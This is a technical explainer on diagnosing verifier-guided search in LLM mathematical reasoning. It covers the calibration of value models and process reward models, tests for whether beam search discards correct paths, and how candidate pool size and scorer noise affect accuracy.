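Sampling many continuations from a step can confirm a single misranking, and it can also separate the value model's error from sampling noise. Comparing scores with observed success rates at each depth would show where the model's error is largest. With n continuations per step, sampling noise adds V(1 − V) ÷ n to the average squared difference between score and success rate, where V is the true probability of success from that step. This adds at most about 0.03 for eight continuations and 0.001 for 256.

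Kazemnejad and colleagues ran this test with 256 continuations per step. Their value networks came from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a value model to determine which parts of a solution to reinforce. The prediction error grew as the reasoning progressed, so on this measure the early scores were the most accurate. A plausible reason is that the training run sampled 64 solutions to each question, so similar openings recurred many times, while most later prefixes were new to the network.

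The value network's scores were accurate on average, but when Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the network picked the best one barely more often than chance. Search depends on this comparison. A network can predict success fairly well by learning which questions are hard, without learning which of several next steps is better.

The TPPO experiments found a similar weakness within individual solutions. Wang and colleagues estimated the true value at several points in a solution by sampling continuations, then checked whether a PPO value network predicted the direction of each change. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one solution, the chance of success dropped by 0.99 when the policy wrongly stated that x = 0 was the only answer, but the network's prediction rose by 0.04.

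They then held the policy fixed and compared two designs. A standard network predicted the direction correctly 50.7% of the time. A network that adds an adjustment to its prediction at each token, as the odds formula suggests, reached 52.7%, or 53.9% after they excluded changes that were small relative to the sampling noise. The improvement is real but modest, and both networks performed close to chance.

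These PPO networks learn from a policy that changes during training, whereas LiteSearch trains its value model on solutions from a fixed policy, so its errors may follow a different pattern. Scores alone cannot show whether a model has misjudged a step. In *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), the scores for intermediate steps of correct solutions clustered near both 0 and 1. A search would discard the prefixes scored near 0, but the paper suggests that some of them may contain real errors, such as coding mistakes. Only continuations from those prefixes could show whether the low scores were wrong.

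### Calibration and ranking

A scorer is *calibrated* if, among prefixes with a score of 0.7, about 70% of continuations succeed. Park and colleagues tested the calibration of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on six policies, sampling eight solutions per question and eight continuations from every prefix. Across policies, the average squared difference between score and success rate ranged from 0.10 to 0.24 on MATH500 and from 0.19 to 0.41 on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Sampling noise accounts for at most 0.03 of each figure, so most of the difference is model error.

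Nearly all of that error came from scores that were too high. It was worst on hard problems, and on MATH500 it was worst for the weakest policy. The figures combine all positions in a solution, but Park and colleagues have published the prefixes and their success rates, so others could break the errors down by step.

One of their experiments isolates the earliest possible score, which the PRM gives a question before any steps are written. They used this score to set the number of solutions to sample, using LiteSearch's budget formula without the depth term and with a target accuracy of 0.99. The formula then gives a single sample only if the score is at least 0.99. With the uncorrected PRM, the average was 1.04 samples per question on MATH500, so almost every question must have scored 0.99 or higher. But the weakest policy, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, solved only 23% of these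 problems in a single attempt.

This score makes sense as a judgement of correctness, because a solution with no steps contains no mistakes, but it is almost useless as a forecast. With so few samples, the Llama model's accuracy stayed at 23%, compared with 48% for best-of-64. After Park and colleagues recalibrated the PRM for this policy, the same formula used 64% of the full budget and reached 46% accuracy.

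Further training on sampled success rates recalibrated the PRM by teaching it to predict a low, middle and high estimate for each prefix. This reduced the average squared difference to between 0.07 and 0.13 on MATH500 and to below 0.08 on AIME. Simpler methods, which apply one correction to all scores, worked less well, especially on AIME. The training also lets the model adjust its estimate to the position of the step.

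Better calibration does not necessarily improve a search. Park and colleagues note that selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a correction that preserves that order selects the same prefixes. A fairly well calibrated scorer can also rank badly. Another PRM, ReasonEval, was reasonably calibrated before any correction, but when it was used to choose among 64 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH500, accuracy was 63%, below the 76% for a single attempt. The poorly calibrated Qwen PRM reached 86%.

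Calibration matters more when a search compares prefixes at different depths. Beam search compares prefixes that have the same number of steps, so it is unaffected if the scorer overrates all first steps equally. Best-first search compares short prefixes with long ones, so if the short ones have inflated scores, it will keep returning to the top of the tree instead of finishing a solution. This may be one reason best-first search so often failed to reach an answer in the comparison above.

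The PRM of Li and colleagues, which also estimates the reliability of its scores, outputs a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which together describe a range of plausible true values with standard deviation

√(μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

Two prefixes can both score 0.6, but the standard deviation is 0.24 with κ = 3 and 0.07 with κ = 47. This standard deviation measures uncertainty about the prefix's value, which more continuations would reduce. The outcome of a single continuation has a separate standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)), however precisely the value is estimated.

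Li and colleagues compared the learned uncertainty with √(μ(1 − μ)) as guides to where to use computation. Their method samples solutions in batches, stops when one is reliably ahead, and otherwise resumes from a doubtful step. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, it reached 26.0% accuracy with the learned uncertainty and 22.4% with a standard PRM and √(μ(1 − μ)). The learned version also used about a fifth fewer tokens. Part of this gain may come from the better PRM rather than the uncertainty estimate. Compared with ordinary best-of-16, the method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens across four benchmarks and two versions of the PRM, with slightly higher accuracy. The results do not separate early steps from late ones.

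### Why weak early scores can still save computation

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used early scores successfully. Four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions to each problem. A Qwen PRM scored these openings, the models finished only the 16 with the highest scores, and a hard vote chose the answer. The problems came from AIME, HMMT and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

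Average accuracy was about the same as with a vote over all 64 finished solutions. It went from 41.2% to 41.5% for the smallest model, from 67.8% to 68.9% for Qwen3-8B, and from 70.2% to 70.1% for the largest. Token use fell by about 70%. For the smallest model on AIME 2024, 64 full solutions took 781,000 tokens per question, or about 12,200 each. Sixteen full solutions take 195,000 tokens and the 48 discarded openings add 25,000, for a total of 220,000.

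Most of that saving comes from finishing fewer solutions. Finishing 16 solutions chosen at random would have taken even less compute, and a vote over 16 may be nearly as accurate as a vote over 64, so the comparison with 64 does not prove that the PRM chose well. A test with openings of different lengths is better evidence. Selection after more than 512 tokens consistently beat ordinary sampling, while selection after 256 tokens did worse, probably because the PRM had too little reasoning to score.

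The opening of these models' reasoning affects the outcome. Liao and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning up to the first "Alternatively", where it usually changes approach, and made it answer immediately. The correctness of this early answer had a correlation of 0.60 with the correctness of the final answer, and final accuracy was 40% lower when the early answer was wrong. Some of the correlation arises because both answers tend to be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones. But the drop was still 33% among the easiest questions and 43% among the hardest.

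They also tested the effect directly by taking the text of a correct conclusion, changing its answer by 1 or 10, and inserting it as the model's own first step. The 7-billion-parameter model then solved 28.5% of the problems, compared with 94.8% when the inserted answer was correct. This is an extreme case, because the inserted text was almost a complete solution. They also used naturally occurring faulty first steps, chosen because two smaller models could not recover from them. With these, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points for most models and not at all for the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B.

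These results are consistent with the finding that most steps barely change the chance of success, because the first steps here are much longer. The faulty ones averaged 1,355 tokens and could contain a whole attempt at the problem, while a first step on GSM8K may be one line of arithmetic. Longer first steps give the scorer more to evaluate and differ more in value from one another.

The method can also work with a less accurate scorer than a narrow search needs. Suppose half of the 64 openings have a value of 0.7 and half have a value of 0.3, and a weak scorer keeps ten good ones and six poor ones. The average value rises from 0.5 to 0.55, which helps the vote, and ten good openings are still left to finish. A greedy search that kept just one opening, with the same odds, would keep a poor one three times in eight.

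## How to test whether the scorer is discarding correct paths

A search can return a wrong answer for two reasons. The policy may never have generated a workable step, which calls for more samples or a stronger policy. Or the policy may have generated one that the search discarded, which calls for a better scorer or a search that relies less on the scorer. Telling these apart takes extra sampling.

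In a 2025 paper, revised in 2026 as *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues examined why guided searches fail. They tested beam search on GSM8K and MATH with two policies, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, using both value models and PRMs as scorers.

### Comparing coverage with repeated sampling

The easiest test uses only finished solutions. The tester runs guided search and repeated sampling on the same problems with the same policy, and compares their coverage at equal numbers of finished solutions as that number grows. Repeated sampling discards no paths, so its coverage shows what the policy can reach without a scorer.

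A follow-up by the same authors, Yu, Li and Wang (2025), *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, gives a clear example. The policy was Mistral 7B, the problems came from GSM8K, and a value model guided the search:

| Finished solutions | Coverage, repeated sampling | Coverage, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% |

The search's coverage is 22.5 points higher than repeated sampling's with one solution, but 5.0 points lower with sixteen. The gap at eight solutions is too small to be meaningful, since coverage varied by about that much from run to run. Going from eight solutions to sixteen added 6.1 points for repeated sampling and only 1.8 for the search.

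In their paper on scaling flaws, Yu and colleagues report the same reversal across both policies, both problem sets and both kinds of scorer. They also report that the scorer's errors do more harm on hard problems and on problems unlike those in its training data. Viable prefixes are rarer on hard problems, so the scorer has fewer chances to keep one.

Repeated sampling needs only one large run per problem. If c of n sampled solutions are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

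1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct solutions out of 32, this gives 70% for k = 8. The formula does not work for guided search, because changing the beam width changes which prefixes survive. The tester has to rerun the search at each width.

### Other reasons for a gap in coverage

This search wrote eight candidates for every path it kept, so it used more computation than repeated sampling to produce the same number of solutions. When the GSM8K results are matched by tokens, the search scores 75.4% and repeated sampling scores 84.7%, with the search behind from the start.

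But that comparison is unfair to the search. The search returns only one solution, so 75.4% is also its accuracy. Eight samples contain a correct solution 84.7% of the time, but a selection method still has to identify it. It would be fairer to compare the search's accuracy with that of best-of-8 or a vote over eight samples.

The search can also lose coverage because its solutions share early steps. Suppose half of the policy's first steps have a value of 0.6 and the other half have a value of zero. Sixteen independent solutions then include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.7^16, or 99.7%. If the scorer instead gives every first step the same score, and the search picks one at random and builds all sixteen solutions on it, the chance of finding a correct solution falls to about 50%, even though the scorer has misranked nothing. On average, 30% of the solutions are correct in both cases.

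Solutions from a narrow search tend to share early steps, so the search needs an informative scorer just to match the coverage of repeated sampling. Counting the distinct first steps among the finished solutions shows how much they overlap. Running the search with candidates kept at random shows how much the overlap alone reduces coverage.

### Continuing from the discarded candidates

A gap in coverage cannot show which prefixes the search should have kept. Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to scorers that misrank candidates and prune every valid path. To check whether this happened in a particular search, a tester can sample continuations from every candidate, including the discarded ones, on the problems the search failed to solve. A candidate is viable if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer.

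The test assigns each failed problem to one of two causes. In a *generation failure*, the candidates at some step include no viable prefix, so the search would have failed with any scorer. The rest are *selection failures*, in which the search discarded every viable candidate.

The shares of generation failures and selection failures depend on the number of candidates as well as on the scorer. Joo and Klabjan divide failures in the same way for a single step of greedy search. If each of N candidates is independently viable with probability p, the policy writes no viable candidate with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.05, that is 66% with 8 candidates and 4% with 64. Unless viable steps are very rare, a search with 64 candidates will therefore have few generation failures, and most of its failures will be selection failures. With fewer candidates, selection failures could be a smaller share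 of the total, even with the same scorer.

Testing every candidate takes a lot of computation. If the search writes 64 candidates at each step and keeps 8, running 16 continuations from each candidate takes 1,024 continuations per step and more than 10,000 for a ten-step search. Checking the kept prefixes first avoids most of this work. If none of the prefixes kept at one step is viable, none of their descendants can be, so the tester can use binary search to find the step where the last viable prefix disappears. This takes about four checks of eight prefixes each. The tester then runs continuations only from the 56 candidates discarded at that step, for a total of about 1,400 continuations.

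Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried a similar shortcut on single solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The shortcut checked an average of 6.6 prefixes per solution and came within two steps of the right place 80.4% of the time. It used the same stored success rates that had defined the right place, so agreement would probably be lower with fresh continuations.

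A sample of about 100 failed problems is enough for a rough answer. If 80 of 100 are selection failures, the standard error of that share is 4 percentage points.

### Lucky and unlucky continuations

A single lucky continuation can make a poor prefix count as viable. Consider a step where all 64 candidates have a value of exactly 0.001. They are equally bad, so the scorer cannot misrank them. The continuation test would still give these results:

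| Result at this step | 4 continuations each | 16 continuations each |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate looks viable (generation failure) | 77% | 36% |
| Only discarded candidates look viable (selection failure) | 19% | 52% |
| At least one kept candidate looks viable | 3% | 12% |

With 16 continuations per candidate, the test shows a selection failure about half the time, even though a perfect scorer would have done no better. This happens because the 56 discarded candidates have seven times as many chances of a lucky success as the 8 kept ones.

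A stricter definition of a recoverable prefix removes most of these errors. Subhnil and colleagues call a prefix recoverable only if its success rate is above 0.1, so one success in 16 (a rate of 0.0625) is not enough. In the example, the chance that any discarded candidate passes this threshold is below 1%. The threshold makes no difference with four continuations, because a single success gives a rate of 0.25.

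In their data, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05, so that one success in 16 counts, changed the share of each failure type by less than two percentage points. Luck therefore had little effect there. But they tested only the prefixes along one solution, while the test on search candidates also includes dozens of discarded alternatives at each step.

Small samples can also miss viable prefixes. If a prefix has a value of 0.1, four continuations all fail 66% of the time, and 16 all fail 19% of the time. If the missed prefix was discarded, a selection failure can look like a generation failure. If it was kept, the search seems to have lost the answer earlier than it did.

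Subhnil and colleagues often saw a success rate of zero at one step and a higher rate at a later step of the same solution, so they judge each prefix by the highest rate at that step or any later one. When they labelled some solutions twice with different numbers of continuations, some of the labels still changed. Repeating the test with fresh continuations shows how many verdicts are stable.

Sampling more continuations does not fix grading errors. A continuation that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument counts as a success, and a sound solution can be graded as a failure if the answer key is wrong.

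### Problems the policy can barely solve

The policy has almost no chance of solving some failed problems, even before the search begins. Subhnil and colleagues classify these separately as *capability gaps*. They sampled continuations from the bare question and from points along each wrong solution, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. At both sizes, capability gaps made up more than half of the wrong solutions.

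Many such problems could still count as selection errors in a test that continues from a search's candidates, because that test makes many more attempts at each question. If the policy solves a question once in 500 attempts, 16 continuations from the question have a 3% chance of including a correct one, while 16 from each of 64 first steps have an 87% chance if those steps are typical of the policy. The question would therefore usually count as a capability gap in the first test but have viable candidates in the second.

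Subhnil and colleagues also looked at solutions that started out recoverable and became unrecoverable partway through. Just before that point, the best success rate still available was usually low. Most of the chance of success may therefore be lost before the step that removes the last viable prefix. Recording each prefix's success rate, and not just whether it is viable, shows where the large drops occur.

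### Comparing the scorer with a perfect selector

Some failures come from a long series of choices, so it helps to test one choice at a time. The tester can give the scorer a pool of candidates for the first step and compare its choice with that of a perfect selector, which always picks the best candidate.

A perfect selector never does worse when candidates are added to its pool. If 2% of first steps are viable, the chance that the pool contains a viable one is 15% with 8 candidates, 73% with 64, and 99% with 256. If the scorer's results stay flat as the perfect selector's improve, the policy is generating good steps that the scorer does not pick. Whole searches can show a similar pattern. The follow-up by Yu and colleagues notes that, with the number of finished solutions fixed, extra candidates had failed to raise coverage and had sometimes lowered it.

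In practice, the tester has to approximate the perfect selector by sampling continuations, which can overstate the selector's success rate. Suppose a pool has 256 candidates, all with a value of 0.1. With 16 continuations from each, at least one candidate will almost certainly have five or more successes, a rate of 31% or higher. Because all the candidates are equally good, any apparent advantage over the scorer is due to luck. To avoid this, the tester can use one batch of continuations to choose the best candidate and a new batch to measure its success rate.

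A test of the first step can also miss later damage. Subhnil and colleagues found that solutions that became unrecoverable partway did so at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. Those were long solutions written without search, so the pattern may differ under guidance, but the finding is a good reason to repeat the comparison at several depths.

The candidate paths used in the test should come from the search itself. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (2026) tested models that estimate how uncertain a PRM's scores are, and used them to decide where the search should branch more. The models did well on held-out data similar to their training data. But the resulting search only matched standard beam search when the policy was instruction-tuned, and it got worse with more computation when the policy was trained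 by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The paper suggests that the search produced prefixes unlike those in the training data. A scorer's results on a standard test set may be misleading for the same reason.

### From coverage to the returned answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one finished solution is correct, even if the search returns a different one. On questions with four answer options, 32 random guesses would cover 99.99% of problems. Guessing is much less likely to succeed in free-form mathematics, but one correct solution among 32 can still lose a vote or get a low score.

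The gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy measures how often the scorer fails to pick a correct finished solution when the policy has generated one. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* found that coverage was significantly higher than best-of-N accuracy, so on some problems the policy generated a correct solution that the PRM did not rank first. The solutions came from repeated sampling, so this gap measures only errors in the final choice, not pruning during search.

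A search that loses coverage may still return as many correct answers. Joo and Klabjan compared best-of-N with PRM-guided beam search at equal numbers of parallel solutions. To match a budget of 64, the search kept 16 prefixes and wrote four continuations of each. Final-answer accuracy was as follows:

| Policy and problem set | Budget | Best-of-N | Guided beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 16 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
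| | 64 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% |
| | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 16 | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| | 64 | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% |

Most of the differences are small, and in three of the four comparisons the search did better relative to best-of-N at the larger budget. The loss of coverage that Yu and colleagues measured therefore does not always lead to lower accuracy, although these comparisons used different policies and scorers.

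High coverage may also be of little use if wrong answers do serious harm. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) studied repeated sampling with a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong solutions. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that the harm from accepted wrong solutions outweighed the benefit of finding more correct ones.

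### A checklist for diagnosing a search

1. **Sample solutions from the bare question.** If almost none are correct, the policy can barely solve the problem. Report such problems separately.
2. **Compare coverage with repeated sampling as the number of solutions grows.** If the search falls behind, it may be discarding correct paths. If it stays ahead, check whether it is still worthwhile at equal token use.
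3. **Count the distinct early steps among the finished solutions.** If there are few, compare with a search that keeps candidates at random. If that search has similar coverage, the scorer is adding little.
4. **Find the step where the last viable prefix disappears, and continue from the candidates discarded there.** If none succeeds, improve the policy or sample more steps. If some succeed repeatedly, improve the scorer or keep more candidates.
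5. **Compare the scorer with a perfect selector at that depth, using fresh continuations.** If only the perfect selector improves as the pool grows, extra candidates are wasted on this scorer.
6. **Measure the accuracy of the returned answer.** If coverage is high but accuracy is low, change how the search chooses among its finished solutions.

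## How many candidates to let the scorer choose among

A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good one, but also more likely to include a bad one that the scorer overrates. The *pool* is the number of candidates the scorer compares at one step, and the *width* is the number the search keeps. Greedy search that keeps one of 64 candidates has the same pool as a beam search that keeps 16 of 64, but it depends much more on the scorer.

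### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose 16 candidates all have a true value of 0.5, and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 16 scores averages about 0.68. With 64 candidates, it averages about 0.73. The average rises even though the errors are no larger, because taking the maximum selects the candidate with the most favourable error.

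An inflated score does no harm when all the candidates are equally good, but it can lead the search to a worse choice when it places a poor candidate above a good one.

### A limit on the useful pool

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculate when this should happen. Their model has a pool of n candidates, of which one is correct and n − 1 are wrong. The correct candidate's quality is higher by a gap D, and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores then exceeds the wrong candidates' true quality by about

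s √(2 log(n − 1))

where log is the natural logarithm. The correct candidate gets no such bonus, because its score is a single draw. Setting the bonus equal to D and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(D² ÷ 2s²)

The square root is an approximation for large pools and overstates the bonus in small ones. With 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33s, while a fuller formula in the same paper gives about 1.77s. The two versions lead to quite different limits:

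| D/s | Largest useful pool, square-root formula | Largest useful pool, fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 |
| 3 | 91 | about 420 |

With either formula, a modest improvement in the scorer greatly enlarges the useful pool, so Dalal and colleagues recommend improving the scorer before increasing the width. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that beam search improved by an average of 5.6% when it used their PRM instead of a Qwen PRM.

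### The test on 5,975 questions

Dalal and colleagues tested the idea on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters ran beam search at widths 1 to 4. At width k, the policy generated k continuations for each of k prefixes, so the pool had k² candidates, which left nothing to select at width 1.

They compared two scorers. One was *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the policy finds its own text, with low perplexity counting as a good score. The other was the Math-Shepherd PRM. Accuracy was as follows:

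| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 2 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 73.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 63.4% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |

Scoring with perplexity did not meaningfully improve Qwen's accuracy, and it lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. Scoring with the PRM raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The choice of scorer clearly mattered, but the results are weaker evidence for the formula because Dalal and colleagues did not measure D or s. They inferred a low ratio for perplexity and a high one for the PRM from the same accuracies that the formula was supposed to predict. They also did not find a width at which the PRM stopped helping, because width 4 already took about a week of GPU time per subject and random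 seed.

The losses with perplexity also need another explanation. If perplexity were unrelated to correctness, choosing by it would be as good as choosing at random, and accuracy would stay flat at every width, as it did for Qwen. Accuracy would fall only if wrong steps tended to have lower perplexity than correct ones. This may have happened with Llama and Mistral, although the standard errors at width 4 were large (3.4 and 2.7 points).

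### When a larger pool should help

The formula's limit comes from the assumption that the pool contains exactly one correct candidate, whatever its size. Going from 4 candidates to 64 then adds 60 wrong ones and no correct ones. But if candidates are sampled independently from a policy and 10% of its next steps are correct, a pool of 64 contains about six correct candidates on average.

Suppose instead that a fixed share p of candidates is correct, and keep the equal, independent, normally distributed errors. Measure scores from the average score of a wrong candidate, so that wrong scores centre on 0 and correct ones on D. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a candidate with score x is correct are

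p ÷ (1 − p) × exp((Dx − D²/2) ÷ s²)

These odds rise with x. Adding a candidate to the pool can raise the top score but never lower it. So as the pool grows, the top scorer is more likely to be correct, even though its score is also more inflated.

The two assumptions give opposite trends. For D/s = 1, the chance that the top scorer is correct is:

| Pool | Exactly one correct: random choice | Exactly one correct: top score | 10% correct on average: top score |
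|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 34% |
| 64 | 2% | 11% | 48% |

The third column uses the standard calculation, set out in *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*, for picking one signal out of several noisy alternatives. The values fall as the pool grows, but random choice gets worse faster. At 64 candidates, far beyond the supposed limit of 3 or 4, the scorer still does seven times as well as chance.

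In the last column, accuracy starts at 10% with a single candidate and keeps rising as more are added. A pool of 64 almost always includes a correct candidate, but the highest-scoring one is correct less than half the time. The scorer's errors therefore limit the gain from adding candidates but don't reverse it.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a single correct candidate is the hardest case, and they call their limit a lower bound on the safe width. A lower bound cannot show that wider searches do harm, although they often describe theirs as if it did.

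*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that best-of-N accuracy never decreases as N grows if the scorer's ROC curve is concave. This curve plots the share of correct candidates above a score cut-off against the share of wrong ones, for every possible cut-off. It is concave if it never gets steeper as the cut-off falls. The normal distributions above, with equal spreads, always give a concave curve. The same reasoning applies to one step of a greedy search, with viable prefixes in place of correct solutions.

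### What can make a larger pool harmful

Widening can therefore do harm only if some high scores are worse news than slightly lower ones. One way this can happen is that the scorer systematically overrates a particular mistake. Suppose 30% of candidates are correct, 65% are wrong in ways that score poorly, and 5% contain a convincing mistake that always outscores a correct solution. The top scorer is then correct only if the pool contains no convincing mistake and at least one correct candidate, which has probability 0.95^n − 0.65^n:

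| Pool | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer correct | 30% | 48% | 64% | 63% | 44% | 4% |

If the scorer only rarely overrates a wrong candidate, the error does little damage in a small pool, but a large pool almost always contains such a candidate. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that, as the pool grows, the accuracy of the top-scoring candidate approaches the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range. Here that share is zero, so accuracy approaches zero.

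The scorer can also make the same error on similar candidates. If ten candidates contain the same plausible mistake, it is likely to overrate all ten. Dalal and colleagues instead treat the scorer's errors as independent because it rates each candidate separately. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, so asking another judge would often repeat the error.

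The mistakes a scorer overrates can vary from question to question, so average accuracy may hide the harm done by adding candidates. Suppose the common mistake outscores the correct solution on 20% of questions. As the pool grows, accuracy falls toward zero on those questions and may rise toward 100% on the others. Overall accuracy then levels off at 80%, even though the larger pool lowered accuracy on some questions.

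Uneven noise is another possible cause. Suppose correct candidates' scores centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong candidates' scores centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Up to a point, a higher score is good evidence that a candidate is correct. Above about 2.85, though, a wrong candidate is more likely than a correct one to get a given score, because wrong candidates' scores are more spread out. A large pool regularly produces scores in that range.

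Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study an extreme version, in which errors are *heavy-tailed*, so very large ones are fairly common. If these errors are independent of true quality, and quality has much lighter tails, then raising the score required for acceptance eventually gives results no better than accepting every candidate. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, raising the required score keeps improving the result. The two reward models they examined looked light-tailed, although they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Many PRMs output probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so a more realistic danger for them is a cluster of wrong candidates scoring close to 1.

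Too small a pool can also make the search discard the right path. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* constructs a case in which the right token has a 2% chance at each position. The search estimates each token's probability from samples, and with 156 samples or fewer it discards the right path at least half the time, because rare wrong tokens that happen to appear several times take its place in the beam. More samples help here because they make the scores more accurate. Ignoring tokens that appear in too small a share of the samples reduces the number of samples needed.

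### Losses that multiply over depth

The argument so far covers a single choice, but a search makes one at every step. Joo and Klabjan analyse a greedy search whose scores contain both random noise and a systematic bias. For any cut-off, the search always picks a non-viable prefix if every viable candidate scores below the cut-off and at least one non-viable candidate scores above it. The failure rate is therefore at least the probability of this event. A weak policy raises this probability because it generates fewer viable prefixes and more non-viable ones that might score high by chance.

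They then add generation failures. A larger pool makes these less likely but also brings in more non-viable candidates, so they warn that extra candidates may not solve the problem. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the failure rate but doesn't show whether the rate itself rises or falls as the pool grows. The Bayes argument shows that a larger pool makes the greedy choice more likely to be viable if the scores have no bias and every viable prefix has a higher true value than every non-viable one. In their model, harm from a larger pool would therefore have to come from bias in the scores.

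Survival rates multiply across steps, so a 5% loss per step leaves about 60% of searches viable after ten steps and only 36% after twenty. To keep 90% viable after ten steps, the loss per step can be no more than about 1%.

Joo and Klabjan also assume that the scorer's noise and the limit on its bias never increase with depth. Early scores correlate less with final answers, which fits this assumption, but the value networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested became less accurate later in the solution. If the assumption holds for a given scorer, extra width is most useful at the start. For example, if the search has a 10% chance of losing the correct path at each of the first two steps and a 1% chance at each of the next eight, it keeps that path 75% of the time. Halving the early risks raises this to 83%, while halving the later ones raises it to only 78%.

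A wider beam reduces the loss at each step, because more non-viable prefixes must outrank every viable one to push them all out. Consider a pool with 12 non-viable candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of outscoring the best viable one:

| Width | Chance of losing every viable prefix at one step | Chance of surviving ten such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 98% |

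Shared errors remove much of this protection. If the 12 candidates form three groups of four near-copies, and the prefixes in each group share a score, one group that scores high by chance can fill a beam of width 4. The chance of losing every viable prefix rises from 0.2% to 14%, and the chance of still having one after ten steps falls from 98% to 21%. Joo and Klabjan's selection method therefore favours prefixes that differ.

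Real searches may tolerate noise better than these examples suggest. Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the PRM's scores in an ordinary guided beam search on 100 MATH500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced accuracy by 12.7% of its original level, and noise three times as large reduced it by 16.9%. The sample is small, but solving many of these problems seems not to have required a precise ranking.

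Small scoring errors can also accumulate and noticeably change the mix of outputs without making any single output wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a task in which a policy writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is acceptable. Suppose the scorer overrates a prefix by 10% whenever it ends in a, and the procedure samples each letter in proportion to its score. After 1,000 letters, the string contains about 524 a's instead of 500, a shift larger than the typical variation of about 16.

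### Choosing a width from a pilot run

D and s are hard to know in advance, so Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small validation set. If width 2 does not help, they take the scorer to be too noisy for a wider search. The set should not be too small, though. If exactly one of the two widths gives the correct answer on 10% of problems, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 points with 100 problems and 1.4 points with 500. A test on 100 problems could easily fail to detect the 2.1 points that Qwen gained from width 2 with the PRM.

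Success with two candidates is little evidence of success with much larger pools. Dorner and colleagues prove that scorers with the same results at small N can have very different results at large N. In one of their experiments, on a GSM8K question, several scorers gave almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. In the example with the convincing mistake, a pilot that stopped at four candidates would show only improvement.

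It is safer to measure the pool sizes under consideration, and a single large sample per question is enough for this. The tester samples m candidates for the same step, scores them all, and orders them from lowest to highest score. The candidate in position r is the top scorer in a random pool of k with probability

C(r − 1, k − 1) ÷ C(m, k)

Summing this over the correct candidates gives the accuracy for a pool of k. Suppose there are 16 candidates, the highest-scoring one is wrong, and the next three are the only correct ones. The top scorer in the pool is then correct 19% of the time for a pool of 1, 48% for 4, 46% for 8, and 0% for 16. Averaging such curves over many questions shows where accuracy stops rising. The sample should be much larger than the largest pool of interest, because the estimate for k = m depends on a single candidate per question.

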